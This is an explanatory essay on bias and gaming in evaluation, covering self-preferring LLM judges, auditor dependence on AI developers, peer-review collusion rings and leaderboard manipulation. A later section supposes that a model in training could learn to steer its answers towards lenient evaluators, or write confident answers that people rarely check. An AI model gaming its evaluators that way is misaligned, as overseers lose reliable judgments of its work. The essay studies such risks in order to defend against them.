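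Even the 86% may not be favouritism, because a model that gets a problem wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answers with an average probability of 62.0%. Subtracting its preference for the substitutes left only 19.3 percentage points. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control.

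That share may not apply to current models. Most judges in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and larger models tended to show more of the remaining bias. Ansari and colleagues tested newer models but without this control or known answers, and their comparison with physicians' judgments is unfinished. GPT-5.6 Sol may rank its own answers highly because it makes the same medical mistake when answering and ranking, or because it is right and the other judges are wrong.

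The right remedy depends on why a model favors its own answers. If it gives higher scores to its own style, rewriting every answer in a neutral style should help, but this won't help if the model can't identify the right answer. In either case, the model is a poor choice as the only judge of its own work.

### Preference leakage between related models

Developers often train one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The student can pick up the teacher's style, and the teacher may then favour the student's answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage*, with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 as teachers. Each teacher answered 30,000 prompts, and the team trained a separate copy of a smaller model on each set of answers. The teachers then compared the students' answers on two benchmarks.

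For each student, the leakage score measures how far its own teacher's verdict exceeds the average verdict of two teachers:

score = (win rate from own teacher − average win rate) ÷ average win rate

If GPT-4o picks its student in 60% of comparisons and Gemini picks that student in 40%, the average is 50%. GPT-4o's rate is 10 points above that average, so the student's score is 10/50, or 20%. The final figure is the average of both students' scores.

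With copies of Mistral-7B as students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The last result might mean that neither teacher favoured its own student, or that both favoured the same style. Because the score includes no independent judgment, it shows that teachers disagree in favour of their own students, but not which teacher is wrong.

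Li and colleagues also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers:

| Relation between judge and writer | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

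The judges were no better than chance at recognising their students' answers. But a small classifier identified which of three students had written an answer with 82.4% accuracy, so the students' text carries traces of their training. In a further test, rewriting the answers to remove their style lowered the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%.

### Does a model have a stake?

These studies seem to have measured a preference for familiar text, so "stake" is probably the wrong word. Names made little difference in Ansari and colleagues' tests, and Li and colleagues' judges favoured students they could not recognise. Panickssery and colleagues use "self" without claiming that a model has any notion of itself. A model would have a stake if it gave a verdict because of the consequences, for instance to stop developers from replacing it, but these studies did not test for that.

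A company that chooses its own model to grade a public comparison can benefit from any bias in its favour, whatever the cause. Ansari and colleagues cite a review that found OpenAI's models were the most common judges in medical AI benchmarks, which could give OpenAI's products an advantage there. It makes sense to apply conflict rules to related models even if the models have no stake in the result, because organisers can often identify the relationship before anyone gives a verdict.

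### Evaluators whom the developer pays or chooses

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the companies building the most capable models, says an auditor's pay should not depend on the findings. It adds that this rule is not enough, because an auditor may still expect a favourable result to bring more work or continued access. It recommends an urgent search for ways to pay auditors without making them financially dependent on the companies they audit.

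The non-profit METR, which assesses risks from advanced AI models, shows that an evaluator can depend on developers without taking their money. METR relies on donations and does not accept them from employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that METR had not accepted payment from these companies for running evaluations. But METR needs access to their models, and developers have provided it for free.

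Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot study of whether AI agents inside the companies could start operating without permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses that the companies could withdraw without public notice and redact their non-public information. They had no right to approve the report. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected the study's design and some of its judgment calls, but stands by its conclusions.

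Letting companies withdraw silently seems the most serious of these concessions. If they leave when the findings look bad, the published results will make the industry look safer than it is, even if every sentence in them is accurate.

Evaluators that depend on a developer for access do not always reach favourable verdicts. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. One critical review can't show that access never affects METR's judgment, but a finding that could put the evaluator's access at risk is more credible than one that pleases the developer.

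Refusing payment may leave an evaluator with too little money to keep people competent to do the work. Barnes notes that METR has to compete with AI companies for staff. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair compensation. One possible compromise is a fund that all developers pay into, with an independent body choosing who evaluates whom.

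Individual annotators can also have a stake in agreeing with one another. Suppose a platform offers more work only to people who match the majority verdict on at least 95% of items. If the majority misses a dosing fault on 10% of items, a pharmacist who is always right will match it only 90% of the time and lose the work. The pharmacist could keep the work by approving answers they know are wrong. This argument is based on incentives, not a documented case, but the remedy is inexpensive. The platform can assess annotators on items with known answers and ask a specialist to check disagreements before counting them as mistakes.

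### Which conference rules carry over

The simplest rule is that no model should judge its own answers, and applying this rule can change a published ranking. In Ansari and colleagues' results, GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth with an average rank of 4.30 and Claude Sonnet 5 fifth with 4.39. Their figures imply that without each model's verdicts on its own answers, Sol's average would be about 4.67 and Sonnet's about 4.47, so the two would swap places.

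Excluding the whole model family resembles excluding colleagues from the same university, but a rule based on family names can miss the closest relationships. Li and colleagues' students were Mistral and Qwen models, so such a rule would have let GPT-4o judge its own student. AAAI's rule about supervisors is a better guide. Organisers could also infer undeclared relationships from models' writing, as AAAI inferred supervisors from publication records. This would be harder than Li and colleagues' test, in which the classifier only had to choose among three known students.

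Peer review's rules on declared funding apply almost unchanged to AI evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends public registers of conflicts and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. It also recommends that auditors avoid depending on one client for much of their revenue. Other industries typically limit one client's share to 10% or 15%, but there are so few frontier developers that an AI auditor might struggle to stay below that.

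A list of shared training data would be useful but hard to check. AAAI could compare declarations with a public database of papers, but most developers don't disclose their training data. Pombal and colleagues note that most models are probably related to some degree, and that there is no settled way to measure how closely. If any overlap counted as a conflict, there might be no judges left. Developers could also try to get a strict judge excluded by claiming that it had learned from their model's answers. Whoever runs the evaluation should therefore ask for evidence and limit the number of exclusions, as with authors' declarations at a conference.

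A panel of judges from different model families is a practical alternative when it is unclear how a judge is related to the model it evaluates. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

### When exclusion leaves nobody competent

Many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors. It proposes that lead auditors hold no direct shares in the company they audit, while everyone else on the team discloses theirs. A recent employee could still answer a narrow technical question as a subcontractor.

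Model judges present the same difficulty. Chen and colleagues found that models that answered questions more accurately also tended to judge answers more accurately, so the best available judge of a new model's hardest work may be the model itself or a closely related one. Suppose a related judge catches 70% of the faults in an output and the best unrelated judge catches 50%. If the developer rejects an output when either judge finds a fault, the two together would catch 85% of faults if their misses are independent, and fewer if they tend to miss the same ones. For a ranking of rival companies' models, the weaker but unrelated judge may be the better choice, because even a small preference for a related model can change the order.

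Disclosure leaves a conflict in place, but it can show readers which verdicts need a second opinion, provided it is specific. For the antibiotic answer, the record could state that the model judge that approved the code came from the same family as the model that wrote it, and that the nephrologist who approved the dose consults for the developer. A hospital could then ask an unconnected pharmacist to check the dose and an unconnected programmer to test the code.

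## Gaming by authors, evaluators and models

Disclosure works only when people admit their ties, and some people hide them. Gaming an evaluation means changing one of its inputs so that an item gets a verdict it doesn't deserve. Peer review has five inputs that people can game:

- the bid, by requesting a paper for a dishonest reason
- the profile, by choosing which past papers the matching software sees
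- the identity, by reviewing under someone else's name
- the text, by wording a submission so that the software sends it to a friend
- the verdict, by scoring dishonestly or pressing other reviewers to do so

Investigators have caught people gaming bids, identities and verdicts. The evidence on profiles and texts comes mainly from experiments.

### How collusion rings came to light

Computer scientists first uncovered a collusion ring in computer architecture, the field that designs processors. In June 2019, researchers told the professional societies ACM and IEEE of rumours that people had broken reviewers' confidentiality and influenced decisions at ISCA, a leading conference in the field. Neither ACM's staff nor a committee drawn from the conference's leadership found tangible evidence, and the committee closed its inquiry that December.

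A month later, new evidence emerged, including an anonymous blog post containing confidential reviewer comments and authors' names. ACM hired lawyers and forensic investigators, who spent more than 800 hours on the case, contacted about 75 committee members and examined several people's devices. ACM's *Public Announcement of the Results of the Joint Investigative Committee (JIC) Investigation* (2021) reports "clear and convincing evidence" that several people had repeatedly shared reviewers' names and scores. They had also asked others to draft messages supporting a submission in the reviewers' discussion. The harshest penalty was a 15-year ban from publishing or reviewing at any ACM venue.

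Two inquiries cleared a conference where collusion had taken place, so an organiser who has found no collusion may have missed it because no whistleblower came forward.

In November 2020 the researcher T. N. Vijaykumar published a blog post warning of possible organised fraud at ASPLOS, another conference in the field. That month the conference's chairs described their precautions in the *Statement on the Integrity of the ASPLOS'21 Paper Selection Process* (2020). They had abolished bidding and chosen all the reviewers themselves. At least five committee members read each paper, and reviewers didn't know one another's names during the discussion. The chairs conceded that one friendly reviewer could still get a borderline paper accepted, but thought that two or three could hardly get a weak paper accepted without someone noticing.

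Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, warned in 2021 that collusion rings had spread far beyond architecture. Times Higher Education's *Researchers plot promotions using conference collusion rings* describes a case he reported from AI and machine learning. By his account, reviewers secretly shared the titles of their papers, which defeats anonymous review. They also hid their conflicts of interest and bid on one another's papers, sometimes from duplicate accounts.

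Reviewers' names can also leak by accident. In November 2025, a bug on the conference platform OpenReview exposed the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs. ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) judged the effect on its own reviewing very minor, because nearly all the reviews were already final. A leak before reviewers have submitted their scores would do more harm, since authors would have time to pressure them.

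### Reviewers who were someone else

An author who can invent a reviewer can approve their own paper without a colluding partner. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenReview's staff found 94 false profiles in investigations in early 2024 and April 2025. The researchers behind them had signed up under other researchers' names and publication records, then tried to get assigned to review their own papers. Some had created several false reviewers to improve their chances.

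All 94 profiles had a verified email address, and 92 of the addresses belonged to reputable universities. Verification showed that somebody controlled the address, but not who that person was. Many conferences also reuse reviewer lists from year to year, so an undetected fake reviewer may keep getting invitations.

The 94 profiles are a minimum, and nobody knows how many more there are. Shah and colleagues recommend linking each reviewer to the account that submitted their earlier papers, because that account is harder to fake than an email address. They also suggest that established researchers vouch for newcomers, and that organisers look closely at profiles created just before a deadline. OpenReview has adopted several of their recommendations.

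Platforms that hire specialists to judge AI outputs could have the same weakness. Checking a medical licence at sign-up confirms that a doctor with that name exists, but someone else may later judge the answer about antibiotics. Unannounced test cases would help, because an impostor without medical training would probably fail them whatever documents they had supplied.

### Gaming the text match

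Some conferences abolished bidding because they thought text similarity was harder to manipulate. Hsieh and colleagues tested this on data from the 2023 NeurIPS conference, with 3,218 papers and 7,900 reviewers. In their experiments, an author made small changes to a paper's abstract, and a colluding reviewer chose which of their own past papers to keep in their profile. Together, these changes moved a reviewer who initially ranked 101st for the paper into the top five about 92% of the time.

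Much of this came from the reviewer's choice of papers. A reviewer who kept only the past paper closest to the submission moved from 101st into the top five 41% of the time, even though the author changed nothing.

The success of the manipulation also depends on how the software combines a reviewer's past papers. When reviewers had several papers in their profiles, the manipulation succeeded 49% of the time if the software used the highest similarity and 32% if it used the mean. Conferences generally prefer the highest similarity because it has seemed more accurate, so switching to the mean may make assignments less accurate. Switching also does nothing for a profile with one paper, where the mean and the highest similarity are equal. Organisers who switch should therefore also require a minimum number of papers, which Hsieh and colleagues found made manipulation harder.

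Readers can't reliably spot the altered abstracts. Participants in an experiment complained about incoherence or inconsistency more often in altered abstracts, but they also complained about ordinary ones, so an accused author could plausibly blame bad writing.

The 92% success rate measures how often colluders reached the top five reviewers for a paper. They may be assigned the paper less often, because the top five still compete for places and workload limits may send any of them elsewhere. The result also concerns people in roughly the right field, since a reviewer ranked 101st out of 7,900 is already in the top 1.3%. But most colluders probably are in the same field, and an organiser who sees a good match has no reason to be suspicious. After Hsieh and colleagues reported their results, the conference platform added safeguards, and one major conference has used them.

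### Strangers who trade bids

The rings Littman warned about were made up of people who knew one another. Researchers now also look for partners on public social platforms, where they post offers to trade bids and high scores at a named conference. In *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, Jinming Xing and Charlotte Brian use game theory to ask why strangers would keep such promises.

Suppose you and a stranger are assigned to review each other's papers. A favourable review of your paper gains you 10 points. Writing a dishonest review loses you 3 points, because it takes effort and risks punishment.

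| | Partner inflates your score | Partner reviews honestly |
|---|---|---|
| You inflate theirs | 7 | −3 |
| You review honestly | 10 | 0 |

In a single round, reviewing honestly leaves you 3 points better off whatever your partner does, because your review doesn't affect the one you receive. Raising the value of publication from 10 to 1,000 wouldn't change this. Both people can work this out in advance, so neither has a reason to bid on the other's paper, reveal which paper is theirs or reply to the post.

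Xing and Brian explain its survival by repetition. Authors always see the reviews of their own papers, so they know if an assigned partner has cheated. Major conferences have deadlines every two or three months, and members of a recruitment group can warn others about a partner who broke a deal. Colluders therefore cooperate if they care enough about future rounds:

minimum weight on the next round = (expected penalty + effort) ÷ value of a good review + cost of bidding ÷ (chance that the bid works × value of a good review)

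A weight of 0 means that the next round doesn't matter, and 1 means that it matters as much as this one. The weight is lower if the partnership may end. Suppose a good review is worth 10, the expected penalty is 1, reviewing takes 4 units of effort, bidding takes 0.3 and a bid works 30% of the time. The minimum weight at which the partnership can last is then 0.5 + 0.1, or 0.6. If a language model cuts the reviewing effort to 0.8, the minimum falls to 0.28, and many more partnerships can last.

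In a simulated population, the same reduction in effort raised the share of people who could sustain collusion from 68% to 92%. The share rose to 95% when authors drafted the reviews of their own papers, a practice that takes reviewers almost no effort and that a ban on AI-written reviews would not stop.

The formula makes collusion look somewhat easier than it is, because it assumes that colluders always detect a partner who never bid and never abandon a faithful one after bad luck. In practice, when a partner isn't assigned a colluder's paper, the colluder can't tell whether the partner bid and lost or didn't bid. A colluder who gives up after one failure will lose many faithful partners, but one who waits for ten lets a cheat benefit for ten rounds. Randomness in the assignment makes this problem worse for colluders.

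The first person to name their paper also takes a risk, because the stranger may report them. Xing and Brian show that naming it is worthwhile if the chance that the stranger is a genuine colluder is at least:

loss if reported ÷ (loss if reported + value of a lasting partnership)

A 25% chance of a partnership worth 30 is enough to justify risking a loss of 10. This may explain why people send evidence against themselves to someone they have just met.

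### What the simulated collusion achieved

No conference publishes the data needed to measure such deals directly, so Xing and Brian simulated a conference with 6,000 papers and 9,000 reviewers. An ordinary dishonest bid raised a colluder's chance of getting the intended paper from 0.3% to 31%. Manipulating the text match as well raised it to 86%.

A deal between two people raised a paper's chance of acceptance from 25.0% to 28.2%. The gain peaked at 4.8 percentage points for rings of four, because members of larger rings competed with one another for the same places. When 5% of reviewers colluded and combined several methods, they displaced 70 papers by honest authors. The average quality of accepted papers fell by only 0.002 standard deviations, because the displaced papers and their replacements were close to the borderline.

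The damage therefore falls almost entirely on the researchers who wrote the 70 papers, and only slightly on readers of the conference's papers. No check of average quality would reveal this harm.

These figures depend on assumptions about penalties, rewards and how colluders behave. Xing and Brian assume that colluders choose the best available strategy, so real colluders may do worse and be easier to catch.

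### Finding rings in the bids

Collusion detectors look for unusual patterns, such as a group whose members bid heavily on one another's papers. Xing and Brian scored several detectors with F1, which combines the share of colluders a detector flags with the share of flagged people who are colluders. A perfect detector scores 1, and none of these scored above 0.322.

That result is better than it sounds, because the test allowed each detector to flag 5% of honest reviewers. With 450 colluders among 9,000 reviewers, even a detector that caught every colluder would also flag about 430 honest people and score only 0.68. A score of 0.322 means the detector caught about 170 of the 450. When colluders combined several methods, the best detector scored 0.216 and caught about 105.

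Proving guilt afterwards is harder. An organiser with the better of these results would have a list of about 600 suspects, more than two-thirds of them innocent, and ACM needed over 800 hours for a single case. Such a list could justify keeping certain people off certain papers, but not banning anyone.

Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion earlier in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*. They added artificial colluders to two sets of bids, one from a real AI conference and one that researchers had built to resemble NeurIPS. When ten colluders bid on all of one another's papers, the best algorithm's list of suspects overlapped with the true ring by 31% on average, measured as the number of people in both groups divided by the number in at least one. At that overlap, a list of ten suspects would include about five of the colluders.

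Less conspicuous collusion rings escaped detection by every algorithm and were still assigned up to 30% of one another's papers in one dataset and 24% in the other. These rings are hard to detect because honest specialists in a small field also bid on one another's papers. Jecmen and colleagues suggest adding other evidence, such as text similarity, to identify reviewers who bid outside their field. That would catch careless colluders but miss those who choose partners in their own field.

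In *CABAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated that kind of ring with language-model agents. They gave the agents the profiles of 140 real researchers and 100 invented papers, and told some to collude in rings of two or three. Each colluder targeted only papers among its 20 best matches. The team then reran the same conference with every agent honest, which is impossible with a real conference.

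| | All honest | Some collude |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted papers that a ring partner reviewed | 28% to 30% | 72% to 77% |
| Average score, 20% of author-reviewers colluding | 4.34 | 4.47 |
| Average score, 50% colluding | 4.34 | 4.72 |

On a 10-point scale, colluders scored their partners' papers about two points higher than honest reviewers did. This raised those papers' average scores by almost 0.9 points. Again, the effect on the whole conference was small, and the 30 highest-scoring papers matched an independent grader's choices about as well as before.

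The agents colluded because they were instructed to, so the two-point gap is weak evidence about people. In Zhou and colleagues' matching formula, the strongest bid added 4 to a pair's score, while text similarity could add at most 1, so a conference that gave bids less weight would probably see fewer captured papers.

The detectors either missed colluders or wrongly flagged many other people. One found 16 of 18 colluders but flagged 89 people in total. Another, which looked only at the strongest bids, flagged about four people on average, three of them correctly.

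### Why a ring of three escapes

A direct swap, in which two people review each other's papers, is easy to forbid. AAAI's software for 2026 penalised swaps between people who had bid on each other's papers. According to Cui and colleagues, the first phase of assignment contained no such swaps, compared with 950 under the previous method. The new program as a whole kept 97.2% of the best possible match quality. Removing the swap penalty in a separate test improved quality by only 0.1%, so the penalty accounted for very little of the loss.

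For 2027, AAAI also heavily penalises swaps that nobody bid for. The organisers will check the reviews from any remaining swaps for poorly justified scores. People who arrange reciprocal reviews risk having their papers rejected or being banned for several years.

Three authors can trade favours in a ring without any two of them reviewing each other's papers. For example, Ana reviews Ben's paper, Ben reviews Chloe's and Chloe reviews Ana's. In Xing and Brian's simulation, a ban on two-person swaps lowered the success of such rings only from 25.5% to 24.9%.

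The ban did little against pairs either, reducing their success from 31.2% to 25.7%. It only stops two people from reviewing each other's papers at the same conference, so lasting partners can still trade favours across conferences, as they normally do. For example, Ana can review Ben's paper in May and Ben can review hers in September.

Boehmer, Bredereck and Nichterlein (2022) study assignments that also exclude longer cycles. If the software forbids cycles of up to three people, a cycle of four is still possible, and each extension of the ban leaves fewer good matches. A ban on swaps is worth having because it has almost no downside, but it is unlikely to stop a determined group.

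It also can't stop "torpedo reviewing", which *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes as a reviewer trying to get assigned a paper they dislike in order to reject it. The reviewer needs no partner, so there is no promise to break or cycle to find.

### Leaderboards for AI models

AI developers care about public rankings much as authors care about acceptance, and they too can gain by choosing what gets judged. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million blind comparisons by volunteers on Chatbot Arena. They found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

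Some of this selection is legitimate, because a developer should release its best model, but scores also vary by chance. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would be about two standard errors above the true value. With a standard error of 10 points, the winner would appear about 20 points better than it was. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting each company to, for example, three private versions at a time.

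Several of the study's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They disclose this and say their own experience with the site prompted the study. The count of 27 versions doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the site. The comparisons end in April 2025, so the study can't show how the site works now.

Voters can also cheat by voting for a favourite model, even when the models' names are hidden. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed that simple word statistics could identify with more than 95% accuracy which model had written an answer. In an offline simulation, it took about 700 dishonest votes to move a model from second place to first, and about 3,100 to move one from fifth to first.

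An attacker would have to submit far more prompts than votes, because the site chooses the two models at random and the model the attacker favours seldom appears. Getting the 700 votes took about 45,000 prompts. A site that let voters choose which models to compare would lose this protection. Huang and colleagues worked with Chatbot Arena on further defences, including logins and tests for automated users. The site already limited how often people could vote, and its operators knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking.

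### Evaluators who pass the work to a chatbot

An evaluator can also cheat by not doing the evaluation. In 2026, some reviewers for the machine-learning conference ICML had agreed not to use language models at all. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the organisers detected 506 who used one anyway. The organisers rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers. Only 51 of the 506 had used a model in more than half of their reviews. ICML did not judge the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

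These reviewers broke the rule even though they were unpaid and faced a severe penalty. Annotators paid per item have a stronger incentive to do so. If a verdict pays $60 and takes an hour, an annotator who copies a chatbot's verdict in five minutes earns $720 an hour.

Evaluators who secretly use a model do the most harm when a developer uses deferral, because the developer sends people the items on which the model judge is unreliable. Suppose the model judge would be wrong on 40% of the items it passes on and specialists are wrong on 10%. If 30% of the specialists' verdicts secretly come from the same model, the error rate is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40%, or 19%, almost twice the specialists' own rate.

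Agreement between evaluators won't reveal chatbot use, since two annotators who use the same chatbot will agree more often. Ordinary test items may not reveal it either, because a good chatbot will pass them. A developer needs test items that specialists get right and current models get wrong, and would have to replace them regularly as models improve. The developer could also ask evaluators to explain their verdicts, though a chatbot can write explanations too.

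### Could a model learn to reach lenient evaluators?

A model in training might game the choice of evaluator without intending to, unlike authors and annotators who cheat on purpose. Suppose a developer's software sends each answer about drug doses to a clinician if it is mostly medical, or to a programmer if it is mostly code. The model gets 20% of doses wrong. The clinician rejects 90% of the wrong doses and the programmer rejects 10%, and both accept every correct one.

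| Style of answer | Evaluator | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly medical | Clinician | 80% + 20% × 10% = 82% |
| Mostly code | Programmer | 80% + 20% × 90% = 98% |

If the developer trains the model on these verdicts, code-heavy answers earn more reward, so training will favour them. The acceptance rate rises from 82% towards 98% while the doses stay as bad as before. This can happen without the model having any information about the evaluators or the software that selects them.

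For this to happen in practice, four things have to be true:

1. *Training moves a model towards whatever its evaluators reward.* The evidence for this is good. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test with similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain may be real improvement, but the model clearly adapted to the kind of judgement it would face.
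2. *Evaluators differ in how much they let through.* This is well supported too. In the grant experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, reviewers far from a proposal's topic gave it higher scores than those close to it.
3. *The wording of an output affects who judges it.* This is true by design if the software matches evaluators to the output. Hsieh and colleagues showed that small changes to an abstract can greatly change a reviewer's rank, although people made those changes deliberately.
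4. *Training can pick up the link between wording and leniency.* This is conjecture. The model would have to vary its wording enough to reach different evaluators, and the same wording would have to keep leading to lenient ones. If the evaluators change every week, there may be no stable pattern to learn. Better answers may also earn reward more easily than a change of style.

A stronger version of the worry is that a capable model would work out how the software chooses evaluators and try to get a lenient one. The model would need to know or infer a good deal about its own training, and the studies of reviewer matching provide no evidence on whether it would.

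The decision to defer to a person may be more vulnerable to gaming than the choice between specialists. Specialists change, but the same model judge assesses every output, and whether a person sees the output depends on the judge's confidence, so training has a stable target. If confident-sounding explanations make the judge more confident, the model being trained could learn to write answers that people rarely check. This too is conjecture, but a developer can test for both problems with little effort.

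A developer can test whether training has changed who judges a model's answers by collecting its answers to the same prompts before and after training, then running both sets through the software that chooses evaluators. This doesn't require paying anyone to judge the answers. If the share assigned to programmers rises from 30% to 60%, the change in the model's writing caused the shift, because the prompts are the same. The shift might be harmless, so a clinician should then check a sample of the answers that programmers accepted.

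Choosing the evaluator from the prompt alone would prevent the problem in this example, but not for an AI agent that sets its own subtasks, because the agent writes some of the prompts. Judging each part of the output separately is safer for such agents. If a clinician checks every dose, however much code surrounds it, the model gains nothing by adding code.

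## Randomised assignment as a safeguard and a measuring tool

Standard conference software always produces the same assignment from the same scores, so a colluding reviewer who raises their score for a paper far enough is certain to get it. Randomised assignment instead draws the pairings at random and caps the probability of each reviewer getting each paper. Jecmen and colleagues worked out the method in 2020. According to Saveski and colleagues, OpenReview has offered it since 2021, and AAAI used it in 2022 and 2023.

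Organisers also know how likely the lottery was to make each pairing, so they can use the reviews they receive to estimate how well a different assignment rule would have worked.

### Drawing an assignment

The organisers first choose a cap, q, on the probability of any pairing. The software then solves the same linear program as for an ordinary assignment, except that x(r, p) is now the probability that reviewer r gets paper p, and it can't exceed q. Finally, it draws an assignment at random so that each pairing occurs with exactly the probability from the program.

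Suppose three reviewers must each take one of three papers:

| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Reviewer B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Reviewer C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Reviewer A wants paper 1 and has raised their score on it from 0.2 to 0.7 with a dishonest bid. The ordinary program gives paper 1 to A, paper 2 to B and paper 3 to C, for a total score of 2.2. If A had bid honestly, A would have got paper 2.

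With q = 0.5, the best solution gives six pairings a probability of 0.5 each: A with papers 1 and 3, B with papers 1 and 2, and C with papers 2 and 3. The software can't flip a separate coin for each pairing, because A might get two papers or paper 3 might get no reviewer. Instead it follows the unsettled pairings in a cycle, from A to paper 1, to B, to paper 2, to C, to paper 3 and back to A. It raises the probability of every other pairing on the cycle and lowers the rest by the same amount, so every workload stays the same. In this example, one coin flip then decides between two assignments. Heads gives the original assignment, and tails gives paper 3 to A, paper 1 to B and paper 2 to C, for a total of 1.2. The average total across the two outcomes is 1.7.

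A real conference has many cycles, and the software can often shift more probability one way round a cycle than the other. If it can shift 0.2 in one direction or 0.3 in the other before some pairing's probability reaches 0 or 1, it picks the first direction 60% of the time. Since 0.6 × 0.2 equals 0.4 × 0.3, the average change is zero and each pairing keeps its intended probability. Each shift settles at least one pairing, and the software repeats the step until every pairing is settled.

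### What the cap guarantees

With honest scores, reviewer A would have had no chance of getting paper 1 under the capped program either, so the bid still helps by raising that chance to 50%. But the chance can't go above 50%, whether A bids, lists past papers selectively or has a friend reword an abstract, because the cap doesn't depend on the score. The same limit applies to a reviewer who wants a paper in order to reject it. Organisers can also set a lower cap for particular pairs, such as people who have worked together.

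Jecmen and colleagues simulated one dishonest reviewer on data reconstructed from the 2018 ICLR conference. The reviewer with the eighth-highest text similarity to a paper was never assigned it without bidding, but could guarantee the assignment by bidding under the ordinary program. A cap of 0.5 halved that chance. For reviewers much further down the list, whose chances were well below 50% to begin with, the lottery occasionally made success slightly more likely because it gives more people a chance at each paper.

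Groups are harder to stop, because the cap applies to each reviewer separately. If A and B are both friends of paper 1's author, one of them will get it whichever way the coin falls. One person with two false accounts would have the same advantage. Most conferences assign each paper three or more reviewers, so the others may outvote a single dishonest one, but two out of three will usually prevail.

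Organisers might therefore want to limit the probability that two particular reviewers both get the same paper. Jecmen and colleagues prove that finding the best assignment under arbitrary limits of this kind is NP-hard, but they solve a useful special case. Organisers divide the reviewers into groups that don't overlap, such as institutions, and allow at most one member of each group on a paper. For this to work, the probabilities of a group's members on any paper must add up to no more than 1. If two colleagues each have a probability of 0.5, the software can shift probability between them so that exactly one gets the paper. If each had 0.6, both would get it at least 20% of the time, however the software drew the assignment.

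On the ICLR data, splitting the reviewers at random into groups of 15 did not reduce the total score below what the cap alone allowed. Even with three groups of 811 people, the total score was 99.1% of that level. The rule therefore has little effect on the score, but it only covers ties that organisers know about. Strangers who meet in an online group to trade bids probably work at different institutions.

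### What the cap costs

With a cap of 0.5, the lottery kept 90.8% of the best possible total score on the ICLR data (911 papers and 2,435 reviewers). It kept only 77% in the three-reviewer example, because there were few good alternatives. A paper that needs three reviewers under a cap of 0.5 must have at least six people with some chance of getting it. Jecmen and colleagues found that a cap of 0.1 was impossible on a small dataset with 24 reviewers, because giving all 24 a 10% chance of getting a paper yields an average of only 2.4 reviewers, and every paper needed three.

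This matters more for AI outputs, which may have only one or two evaluators. Suppose a lottery splits answers about drug doses evenly between a clinician who catches 90% of wrong doses and a programmer who catches 10%. A model in training could no longer get more of its answers sent to the programmer by adding code, but the two evaluators would catch only 50% of wrong doses, compared with 90% if clinicians judged every answer. A developer should set the minimum expertise first and hold the lottery only among people who meet it. Drawing among several clinicians keeps the catch rate high and prevents one lenient clinician from judging every answer of a particular kind.

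### Other defences against dishonest bids

In 2022, Jecmen and colleagues compared the lottery with six other defences on match quality, how well reviewers can express their preferences, the incentive to bid honestly, resistance to attack, the effort an attack takes, ease of adjustment and the amount of computation needed.

| Defence | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of bids | Reviewers must bid positively on several papers | Colluders can pad their bids with papers they are unlikely to get |
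| Random display | Each reviewer can bid only on a random share of the papers | Reviewers may not see their best matches |
| Ban on swaps | Two people can't review each other's papers | It doesn't affect a reviewer who acts alone |
| Geographic diversity | A paper's reviewers must come from different regions | Colluders may live in different regions |
| Bid modelling | Software predicts each bid from text and subject areas, then uses the prediction instead | A reviewer's own bids count for little |
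| Reviewer clustering | Similar reviewers pool their bids, and software divides the papers among them at random | Unusual preferences disappear in the average |
| Capped lottery | No pairing has a probability above q | The best dishonest strategy is obvious |

The strategy in the last row is to bid as high as possible on the target and as low as possible on everything else. Bid modelling is harder to exploit, because an attacker would need to know other reviewers' bids and profiles. But it gives honest reviewers little reason to bid. Jecmen and colleagues compared the papers that each of 1,000 reviewers would get with and without bidding, in a dataset of about 2,500 papers. Bidding changed a median of zero papers per reviewer under bid modelling, against two under an ordinary scoring formula.

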